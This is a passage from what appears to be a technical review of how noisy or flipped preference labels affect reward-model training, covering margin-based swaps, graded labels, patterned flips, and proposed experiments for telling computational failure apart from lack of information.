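Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing which pairs to swap by reward margin. Swapping the hard pairs, which have the smallest margins, nearly eliminated the signal in both networks, while swapping the easy pairs left most of it intact. For DeBERTa, swapping hard pairs changed the order of 40% of test pairs, and swapping easy pairs changed the order of 23%.

The linear theory predicts the opposite. If the labels are initially correct and the score gaps follow a bell curve, the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps contribute 58% of the average of yz in the direction of the true weights. Flipping their labels therefore reverses the average's component in that direction. The 30% with the smallest gaps contribute only 7%, so flipping their labels leaves 86% of the component. In experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, simulated robots also did badly after flips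 on the most clear-cut pairs.

Wu suggests that a reward model learns most from close calls. This is true of correctly labelled pairs, because the logistic loss has a larger gradient on a pair with a score gap near zero than on one the model already orders correctly by a wide gap. But the gradient is largest when a wrong label contradicts a wide gap. A reward model's score gaps also differ from true differences in quality, though that doesn't obviously explain the reversal. This test needs to be repeated before it can show which wrong labels do the most damage.

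### Graded labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that also record the strength of a preference. HelpSteer2 uses seven levels, from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with 0 for a tie. The paper's reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learns thresholds that divide the range of score gaps into seven intervals, one for each level.

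The training labels were corrupted in two ways. Shift noise moves a label one level up or down, and random noise replaces it with one of the seven levels, each equally likely. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public tests of reward models.

| Labels corrupted | Shift, RewardBench | Shift, RM-Bench | Random, RewardBench | Random, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
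| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the stability under shift noise to the learned thresholds. A simpler explanation is that a shift of one level never reverses a preference. At worst, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. Even when every label is shifted, most preferences keep their direction.

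Random noise is also milder than the percentage of labels replaced would suggest. Three of the seven levels favor each response, so a random replacement reverses a preference only three times in seven. Replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of preferences and leaves half of the original signal, the same as flipping 25% of two-way labels.

Replacing half the labels reduced accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions only from 89.7% to 87.8%, but reduced accuracy on its reasoning questions from 80.4% to 61.9%. Small differences in accuracy mean little, since RewardBench accuracy was nearly four points higher with 100% shift noise than with 75%. Afsharrad and colleagues trained only their own kind of model on the corrupted labels, so the results don't show whether it tolerates noise better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

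### Flips that follow a pattern

The usual test flips the labels of a fixed share of pairs at random, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls a standard protocol. Real errors are more likely to depend on the text, which Pan and colleagues call instance-dependent noise. If some pairs have a flip probability above one half, not even a Massart bound holds.

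In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained language models directly on preferences, as in DPO, and found that patterned flips, which depended on response length, usually did far more damage than random flips at the same rate. One method designed for noisy labels performed well under random flips but did worse than ordinary DPO once length-dependent flips became common. Performance declined more gradually with their proposed method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ordering is easily disturbed by a small change to the network.

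*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also makes the chance of a flip depend on the pair. As flips increased, accuracy fell fastest for ordinary methods and less for methods with robust losses. A method that learned to predict which labels had flipped did best.

*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley-Terry reward model falls to chance when half its labels are flipped at random, while a reward model that writes out its own evaluation criteria degrades much less. The paper attributes this difference to its training signal. But labels with exactly 50% random flips contain no information about preferences, so the advantage must come from what the language model learned before this training.

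### What the experiments imply about hardness

Random flips belong to the tractable case. If each label is flipped with probability ρ < 1/2, a reward that agrees with a fraction a of the original labels agrees, on average, with a fraction ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a of the flipped ones. The reward that fits best before the flips therefore still fits best afterwards, and the main effect is that fitting requires more labels. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, which show only that every efficient learner fails on some dataset, even if its output is unrestricted.

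Failure under patterned flips isn't evidence for the theorems either. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and someone flips the labels on some of these, amounting to 35% of all pairs. The labels now favour the shorter answer in 75% of pairs. A reward model that always prefers the shorter answer therefore fits the labels better than the reward people actually follow, disagreeing with 25% of them rather than 35%.

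The preference for short answers now fits the data better than the true reward does, even though it predicts what people want only 40% of the time. When a training method finds this preference, a faster algorithm wouldn't help, because the method has already found the better fit. Most of these experiments measure accuracy on clean test labels, which can't distinguish this outcome from a failure to find a good fit.

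### How to detect a computational failure

To show a computational failure, an experiment needs a reward that fits the corrupted data better than the trained model does. Researchers can plant a good candidate by choosing a reward that the network can represent, labeling pairs with it, and then corrupting some of the labels. The planted reward's disagreement rate with the corrupted labels is an upper bound on OPT, so they don't have to compute OPT.

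Lee and colleagues use a known reward to simulate teachers who make mistakes, skip uninformative pairs or label close pairs as equal. They measure how well robots perform after training, so their results combine errors in the reward model with errors in learning to act. A test of fitting alone would compare the known reward with the trained one, both on the training labels and on new labels corrupted in the same way.

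| How the planted reward compares with the trained one | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It fits both training and fresh labels no better | The corruption favours another reward, or training succeeded |
| It fits the training labels worse but fresh labels better | Too few labels, so the trained model has fitted accidents of the sample |
| It has a lower disagreement rate on both, but a higher logistic loss however its scores are scaled | The logistic loss favours the wrong reward |
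| It has a lower disagreement rate and a lower logistic loss on both | Training failed to find a good reward that exists |

With 30% of labels swapped, DeBERTa lost 4.5 points of accuracy on the original test labels. On freshly swapped labels, the difference would be 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 points, so the model trained on the original labels would fit the corrupted distribution better than the model trained on corrupted labels. The cause may be a computational failure or a lack of information, since the swaps left only as much information as about 26,000 unswapped pairs. Training another copy on 26,000 unswapped pairs would help to separate the two explanations. If it did just as badly, the lack of information could account for the loss.

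Even if training fails to find a good reward, another efficient method might find it. Researchers could measure how the running times of several methods grow with the number of features while the planted reward's disagreement rate stays fixed. Rapid growth for every method would be evidence of hardness, though not proof.

The experiment should also include a case where training is expected to fail. For example, the label could depend on whether a response has an odd number of the properties in a hidden subset of 20, chosen from 100, with 1% of labels flipped. A suitable network can represent this rule and match 99% of the labels, but the statistical query bounds for parity suggest that ordinary gradient training will match only about 50%. Comparing this result with one from real response features would show whether preference data cause a similar difficulty.
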